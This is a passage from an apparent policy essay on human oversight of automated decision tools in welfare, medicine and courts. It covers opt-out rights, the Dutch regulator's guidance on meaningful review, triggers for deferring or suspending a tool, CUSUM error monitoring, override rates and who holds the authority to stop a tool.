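The EU, UK and Californian rules all target decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If an office gives its caseworkers enough time, information and authority, its decisions therefore fall outside Article 22, and claimants can't use the article to keep the tool out of their cases. That makes sense if the purpose is to guarantee a human decision, but it doesn't help a claimant who fears that a flag on the screen will influence even a careful caseworker. Evidence of automation bias suggests it might.

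Organisations also have a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), cites European guidelines under which organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A token reviewer therefore doesn't change the claimant's legal rights. But if the office classes the decision as human, it won't ask for her consent or offer her the safeguards for automated decisions. Her letter has a caseworker's name on it, and she cannot tell that the caseworker spent ten seconds on her file. She loses the protection in practice unless she or a regulator can show that the review was not meaningful.

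The Dutch authority expects a reviewer to consider all relevant facts, including any that the tool lacks. For example, a tool might rate a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, while a reviewer can see that he had a dentist's appointment. If reviewers cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated.

Reviewers also need to understand roughly how the tool reaches its results and how often it is wrong. When a decision, such as a medical diagnosis, requires specialist knowledge, one person may not be able to judge both the case and the software, so the authority suggests a team. It sets no minimum time per case, because that depends on what is at stake, but warns against daily quotas. It also gives the example of a claims handler that tells both its software designers and its reviewers not to favour policyholders too often, so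 the reviewers may not be free to decide even if they have plenty of time.

Formal authority to overrule the tool is not enough either. Polish employment offices received software that sorted unemployed people into profiles, with a handbook that warned staff that the system recorded every change. A trainer told them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Staff rarely overruled the software. Under the Dutch draft, an organisation should still check the quality of its reviewers' work, but not punish mistakes in a way that makes reviewers afraid to disagree.

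An organisation can test whether its reviewers are really checking the system's outputs. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists override rates among the measures that the final guidance of July 2025 tells organisations to monitor. However, a reviewer who never overrides may be inattentive or may have an accurate tool. The draft guidance also suggests planting false outputs to see whether reviewers notice them. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would miss all ten planted errors in only about one in 1,000 tests (0.5¹⁰), so missing all ten is strong evidence that the review is a formality.

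The guidance leaves other parts of Article 22 open, namely when an output counts as a "decision" and when it affects someone substantially, according to the press release for the final version, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). These questions matter for tools that choose whom to investigate, because the person selected may never receive a formal decision about the selection. In an August 2025 letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged the Dutch tax service to plan a check of its automated selection tools against Article 22 and other rules.

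### The case for a right to refuse

In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should have the right to keep AI out of their diagnosis and treatment planning, which is a broader right than any of these laws provides. They base it on the doctor's role in helping patients form and act on their own values, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and patients' rational worries about what such systems will do to healthcare and society.

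In *Data Refusal from Below* (2024), Jonathan Zong and J. Nathan Matias consider refusal from the standpoint of the people who refuse. They argue that refusing a data system is an act of design, because people who refuse are trying to change how the system works. They compare refusals by whose interests they serve, whether they prevent harm or respond to it, how much change they make possible, and who bears the burden of refusing. By these standards, an individual opt-out does well on timing, since it comes before any harm. It does much less to change the system, because the tool is still used to assess everyone else.

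In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which mainly concerns decisions by the state, the law professor Aziz Huq rejects a general right to have a person decide instead of a machine. He considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate, give people a better chance to take part and receive reasons, ensure properly reasoned treatment of individuals, or prevent harm to others. He concludes that none of these justifies a general right, and that a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" would usually address people's concerns better.

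Human decision-makers share many of the faults that people fear in machines. A caseworker can be biased, and the reasons she writes down may not be her real ones. But calibration alone would not be enough to replace a right to refuse, because a calibrated tool can still be inaccurate for particular groups or fail to distinguish between claims. Claimants would need a right to a tool that is both informative and calibrated for people like them, and somebody would have to check that it is.

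### A patient who refuses the better tool

Suppose a tool for examining moles detects 95% of melanomas, which are a dangerous form of skin cancer, and a dermatologist detects 88%. A patient asks the dermatologist to examine her without the tool. If 2% of patients like her have a melanoma, refusing the tool raises her chance of having an undetected melanoma from 0.10% to 0.24%, or by 14 in 10,000. Doctors already let competent patients take far larger risks, for example by refusing surgery that would probably save their lives.

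The comparison with surgery is limited, because a patient who refuses an operation asks the hospital to do less, while one who refuses the tool asks for a different service. If a dermatologist examines every patient anyway, providing that service takes almost no extra work. If the clinic has replaced most of its dermatologists with the tool, it has to find a specialist to see her, and other patients may wait longer.

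Some of Ploug and Holm's reasons for refusal are weaker than others when the tool is more accurate overall. Whether bias is a good reason depends on how accurate the tool is for the patient's group. If the tool detects only 80% of melanomas on dark skin and the dermatologist still detects 88%, a patient with dark skin is right to refuse on medical grounds alone. If the tool is more accurate for her group too, bias gives her no reason to refuse it, though she may reasonably doubt a claim that she cannot check.

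The argument about values applies more to treatment than to diagnosis. The treatment that a tool ranks first for expected survival may be an operation that would leave a pianist with a numb hand, when she would rather accept a slightly greater risk of dying. But whether a mole is cancerous doesn't depend on what she wants. She could accept the tool's diagnosis and refuse its treatment plan, but if the hospital only lets her accept or refuse both together, she has to give up the diagnosis to avoid the treatment.

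Her worry about society would remain even if the tool were perfect. She may believe that hospitals will stop training dermatologists, and not want to contribute to that. One refusal will hardly affect what hospitals do, but people are usually free to act on such convictions when they bear most of the consequences themselves.

That condition explains much of the apparent disagreement with Huq. If the patient refuses a tool that would have caught her melanoma, she is the one harmed. If a defendant opts out of a bail tool and the judge wrongly releases him, he may commit a crime against someone else. Most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the tool when they overrode it, so letting defendants opt out could well increase misconduct. The patient therefore has a strong case for a right to refuse, and the defendant has a much weaker one, although he also has a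 claim to be protected from wrongful detention.

### Delay, worse service and suspicion

A right to refuse is of little use to a person who can't wait for a human decision. Suppose the welfare office decides a claim in two days with the tool and in six weeks without it. A claimant with savings can wait, but one who owes rent on Friday has to accept the tool. The human decision may also be worse than it used to be if the office keeps only a few inexperienced caseworkers for people who opt out.

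*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) uses a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit to explain how choices can look real when they aren't. People "opt" when they confront a life-changing and often irreversible decision as their own, "convert" when coercion moves them into a new outlook, and "drift" when circumstances or procedures carry them along. Ji argues that AI systems can keep the outward signs of opting while pushing people towards conversion or drift. The danger is greatest for people with little money, few trusted advisers and no room for mistakes.

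Ji writes about AI guidance on careers and other life choices, and he offers no measurements. Ticking a box on a benefits form isn't "opting" in his demanding sense, so his argument applies to legal opt-outs only by analogy. But a claimant who accepts the tool because its box is already ticked, or because the alternative takes six weeks, is drifting in much the way he describes.

He also points out that institutions often fix the terms of a decision before anyone chooses, for example by defining need as a predicted cost. An opt-out would not undo this, since caseworkers could apply the same definition to the claimant by hand.

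A low opt-out rate is weak evidence that people are happy with a tool. If 2% of claimants opt out, the rest may trust the tool, not know they have a choice, or be unable to wait for a human decision. An office could test whether delay deters people by offering some claimants, chosen at random, a human decision that is as fast as the automated one. If 15% of this group opted out, delay would be deterring most of the claimants who wanted a person to decide.

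Claimants may also fear that refusing will look like an admission. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claimants opt out, and the office has overpaid 20 of them, compared with 80 of the other 900. The risk among those who refuse is 20%, more than twice the 9% among the rest. But the office's threshold for an investigation is 25%, so refusing would not justify one. Eighty of the 100 have done nothing wrong, and investigating them for opting out would deter others from doing so. To prevent this, the office could keep the opt-out off the screen that caseworkers use and investigate people who refuse only on the same evidence as anyone else.

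### When many people opt out

Each opt-out takes the welfare office 15 extra minutes, so its 33 spare hours a week cover about 133 opt-outs. If 200 people opt out every week, the office is short by nearly 17 hours a week, the time it needs for 40 unaided decisions. If only people who opt out have to wait, 400 of them are in the queue after ten weeks. Each new one then waits two and a half weeks, although no manager decided to penalise refusal.

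If the office spreads the delay over everyone instead, people who accepted the tool wait longer because others refused it. It could hire more caseworkers at taxpayers' expense. The choice depends partly on a judgement about what the right to refuse is for. If the right protects people from a tool that might wrong them, making them wait longer for refusing defeats its purpose, and the office should include the extra staff in the cost of running the tool.

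A steady number of opt-outs also helps keep caseworkers in practice in case the office has to suspend the tool. But caseworkers' results on these claims are a poor measure of how well they would do on all claims, because people who opt out differ from those who don't. Opt-outs therefore can't replace a random sample of claims decided without the tool.

When people opt out, the tool can also get worse for those who stay. Suppose half of self-employed claimants opt out because they distrust it. If developers retrain the tool only on the claims it handled, they have half as many examples of self-employed people, and perhaps only those with the simplest accounts. The tool may then make more mistakes about the remaining self-employed claimants, many of whom stayed because they could not wait. Training the tool on caseworkers' decisions as well would fill the gap, but the people who opted out may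 object to that too. Their choice not to be scored does not by itself settle whether the office may use their cases to score others.

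## Conditions that should trigger each mechanism

A claimant can opt out without giving a reason, but the other refusal mechanisms need a trigger, a stated condition that activates them. "Suspend the tool if its error rate doubles" is a trigger, as long as somebody measures the error rate and somebody has the authority to act on it. "Use the tool responsibly" is too vague to be one, because two managers could both claim to follow it while one keeps a faulty tool running and the other switches it off.

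Some triggers are problems in a single case, such as a missing payslip, and others are problems in the whole system, such as a rising error rate. An office that suspends its tool over one incomplete claim delays all the others. But if caseworkers have to override a systematic fault claim by claim, the office relies on them to notice it every time.

### Triggers in a single case

Software can easily detect missing data, but only if it is programmed to check. Otherwise it may replace a missing value with zero and produce a score that looks normal, as happened at the Allegheny hotline. A check of the required fields can defer the case before it is scored. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (Sconfienza, 2026) recommends recording defects such as motion blur, so that software can stop automatically when an image is unsuitable. If someone can supply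 the missing data, postponement is better than deferral, because the office can hold back the score until, for example, a payslip arrives. Contradictions are harder to find because each entry may be valid by itself, as when a claim form describes a claimant as living alone but the tax record shows a spouse at the same address.

A case can also be complete but unlike the training data. Suppose claimants in the training data earned €1,500 a month on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of €400. A claimant who earns €3,900 is six standard deviations above the average, so the tool should defer the claim even if it scores it with high confidence. Chow's rule would not defer such a high-confidence claim, because it relies on that confidence. Checking one field at a time misses odd combinations, such as a claimant aged 19 with 30 years of contributions.

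No software check can find a relevant fact that is absent from the data, so this trigger depends on the decision-maker. When she knows such a fact, she should override the tool and record the fact, where she learned it and why it changes the answer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 of the AI Act into questions for employers, including when a person should override the output and whether she can also do so outside the predefined cases. A list of accepted reasons makes overrides more consistent but can miss valid ones. For example, a broken leg is a good reason to override a formula's prediction that someone will go to the cinema, but nobody would have thought to list it.

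People can use a sound score outside its stated purpose. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hypothetical employer whose tool predicts whether applicants will stay in a job for a year. Managers take a low score as a sign of poor diligence, which the tool doesn't measure, since people also leave because of bad working conditions. Only someone who watches how managers use the score can detect this misuse. Mukundan and colleagues would require the employer to drop the claim about diligence, including from the reasons it gives for rejections. The employer could withhold the score from managers until they stop making that inference.

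### Triggers in the whole system

An office that wants to act on unequal errors first has to choose a measure of inequality. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, compare groups a and b with

max(|TPR_a − TPR_b|, |FPR_a − FPR_b|).

TPR is the share of true cases that a tool flags, and FPR is the share of other cases that it flags by mistake. Suppose a welfare tool flags 90% of overpaid employees and 70% of overpaid self-employed claimants, a TPR difference of 20 percentage points. If it also flags 8% of correct claims from employees and 12% from self-employed claimants, the FPR difference is 4 points. The measure is the larger difference, 20 points. But the FPR difference may matter more to claimants, because it concerns needless investigations. For sepsis alerts, Roy and colleagues would monitor missed cases, since delayed treatment can kill.

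A gap may exist even if none is found. If the self-employed group contains only 30 overpaid claimants, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

A change in the population and a rise in error are separate triggers because either can occur without the other. Claimants may become younger without the tool making more mistakes, and a new law can make the tool wrong about claims that look the same as before. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for falling performance.

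A serious incident or the loss of a legal basis can justify suspending a tool without statistical evidence that it performs badly. If a patient dies after a tool recommended discharge, the hospital has reason to stop using the tool while it investigates, even though this is only one error among thousands of recommendations. If a court rules that an agency has no power to use a tool, the agency has to stop using it, however accurate it is.

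The table matches each trigger with a mechanism. The pairings follow from how the mechanisms work, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Trigger | Mechanism | Evidence needed | Who may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or contradictory data | Deferral, or postponement if someone can supply the data | A failed check on required or related fields | Software, under a rule the organisation has set |
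| Input unlike the training data | Deferral, or withholding for a known category | A distance from the training data above a set limit | Software for one case, the tool's owner for a category |
| Relevant fact missing from the tool's data | Override | The fact, its source and its effect on the answer | The decision-maker |
| Use outside the stated purpose | Withholding | A comparison of actual use with the stated purpose | The decision-maker for one case, the tool's owner for all such uses |
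| Rising error | Suspension, if the fallback would do better | An alarm, confirmed on further cases | A senior person on duty |
| Unequal error between groups | Withholding for the affected cases, or suspension | Error rates by group, from enough confirmed cases | The oversight committee |
| Changed population | Withholding for the new group, or suspension if staff cannot identify it | A shift in the inputs and a test on recent cases | The tool's owner or the committee |
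| Serious incident | Suspension | A credible report that the tool contributed | A senior person on duty |
| Lost legal basis | Withdrawal, or suspension if the basis may return | A ruling, a repeal or an expired authorisation | The head of the organisation, a court or a regulator |

### Cumulative-sum charts

Suppose the welfare tool's recommendations are normally wrong in 5% of cases, and the office wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 10%. It could compare monthly error rates, but when a fault begins on the 20th, the good weeks before it dilute the figure. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids fixed periods by updating a running total S after every checked case:

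S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + w_t).

The weight w_t is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at a 10% error rate divided by its probability at a 5% error rate. An error is twice as probable at 10%, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the total. A correct result has a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.95, so it subtracts 0.054. One error therefore outweighs 12 correct results. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit that people choose beforehand. With a limit of 3, five errors among 13 consecutive cases are enough.

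At an error rate of 5%, the total tends to fall by 0.017 per case (0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.054) and so stays near zero. At 10%, it tends to rise by 0.0207 per case, and at that rate it would go from zero to 3 in roughly 145 cases. The average wait is shorter, at about 111 cases, because the total stops at zero and an early run of correct results can't push it into negative values.

A lower limit brings faster detection but more false alarms. The last two columns assume that the office checks 50 random claims a week.

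| Limit | Cases to detect a rise to 10% | Cases until a false alarm at 5% | Weeks to detect the rise | Weeks until a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 375 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 111 | 1,270 | 2.2 | 25 |
| 4 | about 160 | about 3,800 | 3.2 | 76 |

These are averages, and false alarms come at irregular intervals. In simulations of a similar chart for the calibration of scores, *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) found that the time until a false alarm closely followed a geometric distribution, so a false alarm is about equally likely at every step. If the same is true here, an office with a limit of 3 has roughly a 40% chance of a false alarm in the first 13 weeks.

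The office can also chart the tool's inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the usual formula for an upward shift:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − μ − k).

Here x_i is the new value, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance, often half a standard deviation. The limit is commonly four standard deviations. If claimants' ages average 42 with a standard deviation of 12, then k is 6 and the limit is 48. A rise in the average age to 54 adds 6 per claim, so the alarm comes after about eight claims. If the values follow a bell curve, a pair of these charts, one for rises and one for falls, produces a false alarm about every 170 values. An office with 1,000 claims a week would have around six false alarms a week, so it should chart the daily average instead.

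Roy and colleagues used a CUSUM chart to track the gap in error rates between groups of artificial patients. At their reference limit, the chart raised 27 false alarms and missed eight changes. False alarms and missed changes both depended much more on the randomly generated set of patients than on the disease. A limit that works in one hospital may therefore fail in another, even if both use the same tool for the same illness.

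### Late outcomes and altered outcomes

A CUSUM can only use cases with known outcomes. Suppose investigators take six months to establish whether a claim was correct, and the tool's error rate doubles today. The first affected outcomes arrive in week 26, and the alarm comes in week 28. By then the tool has scored about 28,000 claims and made 1,400 extra errors. Lowering the alarm limit from 3 to 2 would trigger the alarm less than a week earlier and avoid only about 45 of those errors.

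The first outcomes to arrive can also give a misleading error rate. Suppose the tool gets five of 100 claims wrong, and claimants complain about four of these within a month. In the same month, investigators confirm that 20 of the other 95 were right. The early results show four errors in 24 cases, or 17%, although the true rate is 5%. The office can prevent this by counting each claim only after a fixed follow-up period.

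Another option is a chart designed for the time until an event. Gomon, Nelissen and Putter (2022) developed one in *CGR-CUSUM* and tested it in simulations and on a Dutch register of joint replacements, where it could detect problems faster than other common methods. They warn that wrong settings can cause both false alarms and long delays in detection.

While it waits for outcomes, the office can ask experienced caseworkers to re-decide 50 random claims a week without seeing the tool's output. Their answers arrive in days, though some will be wrong. Selective labels are a worse problem than delay, because the office never learns the outcome of a claim that nobody investigates.

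Doctors' response to a tool's warning can change the outcome it predicted. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 60 of whom will deteriorate without treatment. If doctors successfully treat 20 of the 60, the other 40 deteriorate and the tool seems to be right 40% of the time. If they come to trust the tool and successfully treat 50, only 10 deteriorate and it seems to be right 10% of the time. An alarm based on apparent errors would therefore go off when the tool was preventing the most harm.

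*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated doctors beginning to rely more on an unchanged tool. A plain CUSUM chart gave far too many false alarms, while a chart of outcomes among untreated patients with a given score kept false alarms at the intended level. The second chart works only if treated and untreated patients with the same score have the same underlying risk, but doctors usually treat the patients who look sicker.

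Many hospitals may have no such monitoring. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for monitoring after introduction.

### Override rates as a signal

Override rates are available immediately, which makes them tempting as a substitute for outcomes. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and staff override a share a of the wrong ones and a share b of the right ones, then the override rate is

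R = ea + (1 − e)b.

An office that knows only R has one equation with three unknowns. An override rate of 10% fits very different situations:

| Situation | Wrong recommendations (e) | Wrong ones overridden (a) | Right ones overridden (b) | Override rate (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good tool, excellent staff | 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Bad tool, passive staff | 40% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Good tool, overrides at random | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

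Checking random samples of both overridden and followed recommendations helps show whether staff are catching the tool's errors. Checking only the overrides would miss the errors that staff let through. Suppose staff override 100 of 1,000 recommendations, and an expert checks 50 of the overridden ones and 50 of the followed ones. If the tool was wrong in 45 of the overridden sample and one of the followed sample, it made about 108 errors in all and staff caught about 83% of them. If it was wrong in five of each, it made about 100 errors and staff caught about 10%, the same share they would expect to catch by overriding 100 recommendations at random.

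The table lists common explanations for a high or low rate and the further data that would support each one.

| Override rate | Possible explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| High | The tool is often wrong | Most overrides are right and many involve one type of case |
| High | The tool gives too many alerts | Staff dismiss them in seconds, and read more of them when there are fewer |
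| High | Staff distrust a good tool | Most overrides are wrong |
| Low | The tool is good | Experts find few errors in the recommendations that staff followed |
| Low | Staff are passive | They miss planted errors and approve difficult cases as fast as easy ones |

To find out whether a tool is bad or just produces too many alerts, a hospital could raise the alert threshold for a randomly chosen half of its doctors. If those doctors override far fewer alerts and miss hardly any more sick patients, the original threshold was too low. For staff who passively accept the tool's output, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training with cases the tool is known to get wrong, and rules that ensure nobody's career suffers for overriding it.

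Changes in the override rate can be more informative than its level. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes clusters of overrides among the signals that senior radiologists should review. If 12 of a week's 15 overrides concern scans from one machine, the hospital can start by checking that machine. A falling rate can also be a warning sign. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) warns that automation bias may increase when radiologists are tired or short-staffed, so overrides could become rarer when patients need them most. These changes are hard to interpret because there is no known normal pattern to compare them with. For courts, *Man and machine* (2026) calls for more long-term studies of how people's overriding changes.

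An unusual override rate should therefore prompt an investigation rather than a suspension. Suspending a tool automatically above a certain rate would also let staff who dislike it switch it off by overriding everything, and would give managers who like it a reason to discourage overrides.

### Conditions that cannot be traded off

An office could combine its triggers in a weighted score. Suppose it stops a payment when a claim gets at least 80 points: up to 40 for a match with tax data, up to 30 for earlier overpayments, up to 20 for the tool's confidence, and 10 if the claimant has had a chance to respond. A claim that gets the maximum for the first three scores 90, so the office stops the payment even if the claimant has had no chance to respond.

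Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, proposes a "Right-to-Act" rule under which a decision goes ahead only if it meets every required condition. No amount of evidence on other points can make up for a failure. If a condition fails, the system defers the case, passes it to someone more senior or requests more information. In Lavi's example, repeated flags and a high confidence score support disabling a user's account, but the platform's software may not do so yet because nobody has checked whether someone else had taken over the user's device.

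Lavi also offers a proof that weighted scores cannot guarantee a required condition unless they become hard constraints. The proof assumes that the other signals can reach the threshold without the required one, which is not always true. If the office gives 40 points for hearing the claimant and raises the threshold to 100, the other three signals provide at most 90 and no payment can stop without a hearing. The score then contains a hard constraint, as Lavi says it must, but the constraint is implicit in the point values. An explicit rule that no payment stops without a hearing is safer, because someone who later adds a signal worth 10 points would remove the implicit constraint without noticing.

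Required conditions block some claims wrongly, because checks are sometimes wrong. If the office sets ten conditions and the software wrongly reports each as unmet in 2% of claims, it will block about 18% of the claims that meet them all (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 1,000 such claims a week, caseworkers would have to decide about 180 without the tool. At 15 extra minutes each, they would need about 46 hours, and the office has 33 to spare. Required conditions suit requirements that no benefit could outweigh, such as a legal basis or a hearing. A somewhat unusual income is better weighed alongside other considerations. Lavi does not explain how to choose the conditions.

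Others apply the same idea to approving a whole tool. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) offers laboratories a scorecard with 100 points across ten areas, including safety, fairness and monitoring. High scores elsewhere cannot offset an unmet critical requirement. Without that rule, a tool that nobody had assessed for safety could still score 90 if each area carried ten points. Mukundan and colleagues likewise reject averaging a serious weakness into a single risk score.

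None of the three papers tests its proposal. Lavi's case is hypothetical, Yousef and colleagues describe their framework as not formally validated, and Mukundan and colleagues say theirs needs empirical evaluation. Kelly (2025), in *The Epistemic Suite*, suggests having a language model recommend when people should begin, pause or defer an examination of its own output, and keep a log of suspensions. An additional problem with this proposal is that the model would carry out part of the check on itself. CUSUM charts have much better support, at least in simulations.

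### Stop thresholds

Recent medical guidance consistently advises hospitals to decide in advance when to stop using a tool. Yousef and colleagues recommend warning and stop thresholds that trigger an investigation, escalation, a supervised update or, if safety is threatened, a temporary suspension. Sconfienza recommends monitoring with "stop rules" and a clear owner. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists possible criteria, including worse calibration, unacceptable gaps between groups, more false positives and clinically important missed cases. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* makes a similar recommendation to public health agencies, and *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* makes one to research ethics boards.

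This agreement is among people making proposals. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found repeated calls for explicit criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring tools, but cautions that they do not amount to a validated checklist. Yousef and colleagues let each laboratory set its own numerical thresholds. This is sensible because the right threshold depends on how common faults are and how good the fallback is.

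Faults are rare, which is one reason to have two levels. Suppose the welfare tool develops a real fault once in every 10,000 checked claims. With a limit of 3, the CUSUM also produces about eight false alarms over those claims, so only about one alarm in nine is real. With a limit of 4, between one in three and one in four alarms are real. If an office suspended the tool at every alarm, the tool would be working properly in most of those cases.

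The first alarm should therefore lead to a closer look. If the office checks 200 more claims, it should find about ten errors if nothing has changed and about 20 if the error rate has doubled. Suspending the tool at 16 or more errors would wrongly stop a sound tool in about one check in 20 and miss a doubled error rate in about one in seven. At 25 minutes a claim, the check takes 83 hours of caseworkers' time, which may be why organisations put it off.

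### The harm of stopping a useful tool

The decision to suspend a tool requires a comparison with the fallback, but a CUSUM compares the tool only with its own past. Suspension can therefore be wrong even when the alarm is correct. If an office handles 1,000 claims a week and its caseworkers make errors in 12% of them without the tool, suspending a tool whose error rate has risen from 5% to 10% adds 20 errors a week. The office would do better to repair the tool while it is running, or to withhold its output for the type of claim that causes the trouble. If the alarm was false and the tool still errs in only 5% of claims, a four-week suspension causes 280 extra errors and a backlog.

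People who depend on a tool may also do worse without it than people who never had it. Mukundan and colleagues describe a field experiment by Bastani and co-authors with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with access to GPT-4 did better in practice sessions, but worse than the control group once they lost access. A version designed for tutoring largely avoided this problem. Experienced caseworkers may lose less than students, who are still learning the subject, but new staff who have always worked with a tool are in a similar position to the students.

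Comparing error rates can't justify using a tool that has lost its legal basis. For a serious incident, the comparison has to include how bad the errors are, since one preventable death outweighs many small overpayments.

### Who may stop a tool

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes two questions for an organisation's leaders: who monitors the system, and what would cause them to shut it down. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require that, before relying on a tool for important decisions, an institution "Name who can suspend use" and explain how it would reconsider the decisions already affected. If evidence later contradicted a basic assumption behind the tool, the institution would have to suspend the affected use and find out how far the problem extended.

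Gaube and colleagues divide this authority among three levels, using the example of a tool that detects bleeding in head scans. The radiologist reading a scan may override the output or stop displaying it. Senior radiologists and safety teams, who see patterns across many scans, may restrict or suspend the tool. Regulators may restrict its use or withdraw its certification. *From Static Records to Virtual Digital Patients* adds a role for developers, who can repair a model or return to an earlier version, while the hospital suspends access and preserves the evidence. The hospital should secure the logs first, because an update could make the fault impossible to reproduce.

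Naming several people who can suspend a tool can be as bad as naming nobody, because each may assume that another is dealing with it. Gaube and colleagues list this diffusion of responsibility among the risks. One person should be on duty at any time, with a deputy for absences, and neither should have targets that depend on the tool's speed. Gaube and colleagues also warn of the "normalisation of deviance", in which people get used to a fault and stop regarding it as one. Written thresholds help because a manager who wants to keep the tool running after an alarm has to overrule a rule openly.

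### Restarting

The conditions for restarting should match the trigger. After a court ruling, the office needs a new legal basis, which a better model won't provide, while after an incident it needs to know the cause. Yousef and colleagues recommend a named approver, a way to return to the previous version, and revalidation before reactivation where a change in equipment, workflow or software warrants it. They treat retraining as an option once the cause is known, not as an automatic response. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* also requires renewed validation after any material update.

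After a rise in error, the office can reverse the CUSUM to test whether the repaired tool has recovered. The tool scores claims with its results hidden, and the office keeps a total that may fall below zero. Each correct result adds 0.054 and each error subtracts 0.693. When the total reaches 3, the results are about 20 times more probable at an error rate of 5% than at 10%. A tool that still erred in 10% of cases would have at most a 5% chance of reaching 3. A tool that has returned to 5% needs about 180 claims on average, or 56 if it makes no errors. At 50 checked claims a week, 180 claims take about three and a half weeks, plus the time it takes for outcomes to arrive.

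The test claims must include enough of the kind that caused the alarm. If the fault affected a new type of claim that makes up 1% of the total, a random sample of 180 claims would contain only about two, and the tool could pass without a proper test of the repair.

Hidden scores also can't show how people will react when the output returns. Yousef and colleagues make this point about introducing a tool for the first time, and recommend a controlled trial with real users after the silent one. The office could likewise give the tool back to a few caseworkers first. It could also start the new chart at 1.5 instead of zero, so that fewer errors would be enough to raise the alarm if the fault came back.

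## Refusal compared with explanation, oversight and appeal

A welfare office can guard against a tool's mistakes without letting anyone refuse the tool. It can explain each recommendation, have a person review it, and let claimants appeal. If these safeguards caught nearly every mistake, refusal mechanisms would mostly add cost. The argument that they can't replace refusal has four premises:

1. A person has authority over a decision only if she can decide otherwise.
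2. An explanation informs people, but it does not change what happens if nobody acts.
3. A tool's output influences any reviewer who has seen it.
4. An appeal comes after the harm and depends on the person harmed to start it.

Even if all four are true, they show only that the other safeguards leave gaps. Whether refusal fills those gaps depends on the mechanism. For example, a caseworker considering an override has seen the output too.

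A hypothetical benefits claim illustrates the gaps. Elena's job ended in March, and she now receives €300 a month in benefits. Her former employer sent the welfare office a letter confirming the date, but a clerk filed it under another name, so the database still lists her as employed. The tool therefore recommends stopping her payments. Its confidence is high because most claimants listed as employed are receiving too much.

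### The power to decide otherwise

If the software only lets a caseworker confirm the recommendation, her signature does nothing for Elena. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) finds that policies calling for "meaningful" oversight generally expect the reviewer to have the competence and authority to disagree with the tool.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, on the grounds that the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that this reasoning is circular, because there is no reason to use a score that is never allowed to change a sentence, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

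One objection to the first premise is that people can exercise judgement without having an alternative. Suppose a caseworker reads a whole file, concludes that the payments should stop, and then discovers that the software would have blocked any other answer. She did judge the case, and she can fairly take responsibility for her reasoning. But she had no authority over the outcome, because the payments would have stopped even if the file had convinced her that they should continue.

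A more practical objection is that letting officials depart from a rule leads to unequal treatment. Green describes the dilemma of officials who have to treat everyone alike and also respond to individual circumstances. If a pension starts at 67, caseworkers shouldn't be able to change that for people they like. The premise therefore applies only to decisions that call for judgement. Elena's caseworker needs only the authority to correct the database, not discretion over whether people with jobs qualify. An office can grant that authority without making its decisions less consistent.

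### Explanations and over-reliance

Explanations are supposed to help people tell a tool's good recommendations from its bad ones. In early experiments, people who saw explanations made better decisions, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped in that way. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the tool alone did better than the people using it in those experiments. Anything that made people follow the tool more would therefore have improved their results, even a poor explanation. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the tool, while the tool alone was right 87.0% of the time.

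Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the tool were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 participants to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. The others saw the tool's recommendation and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases in the review.

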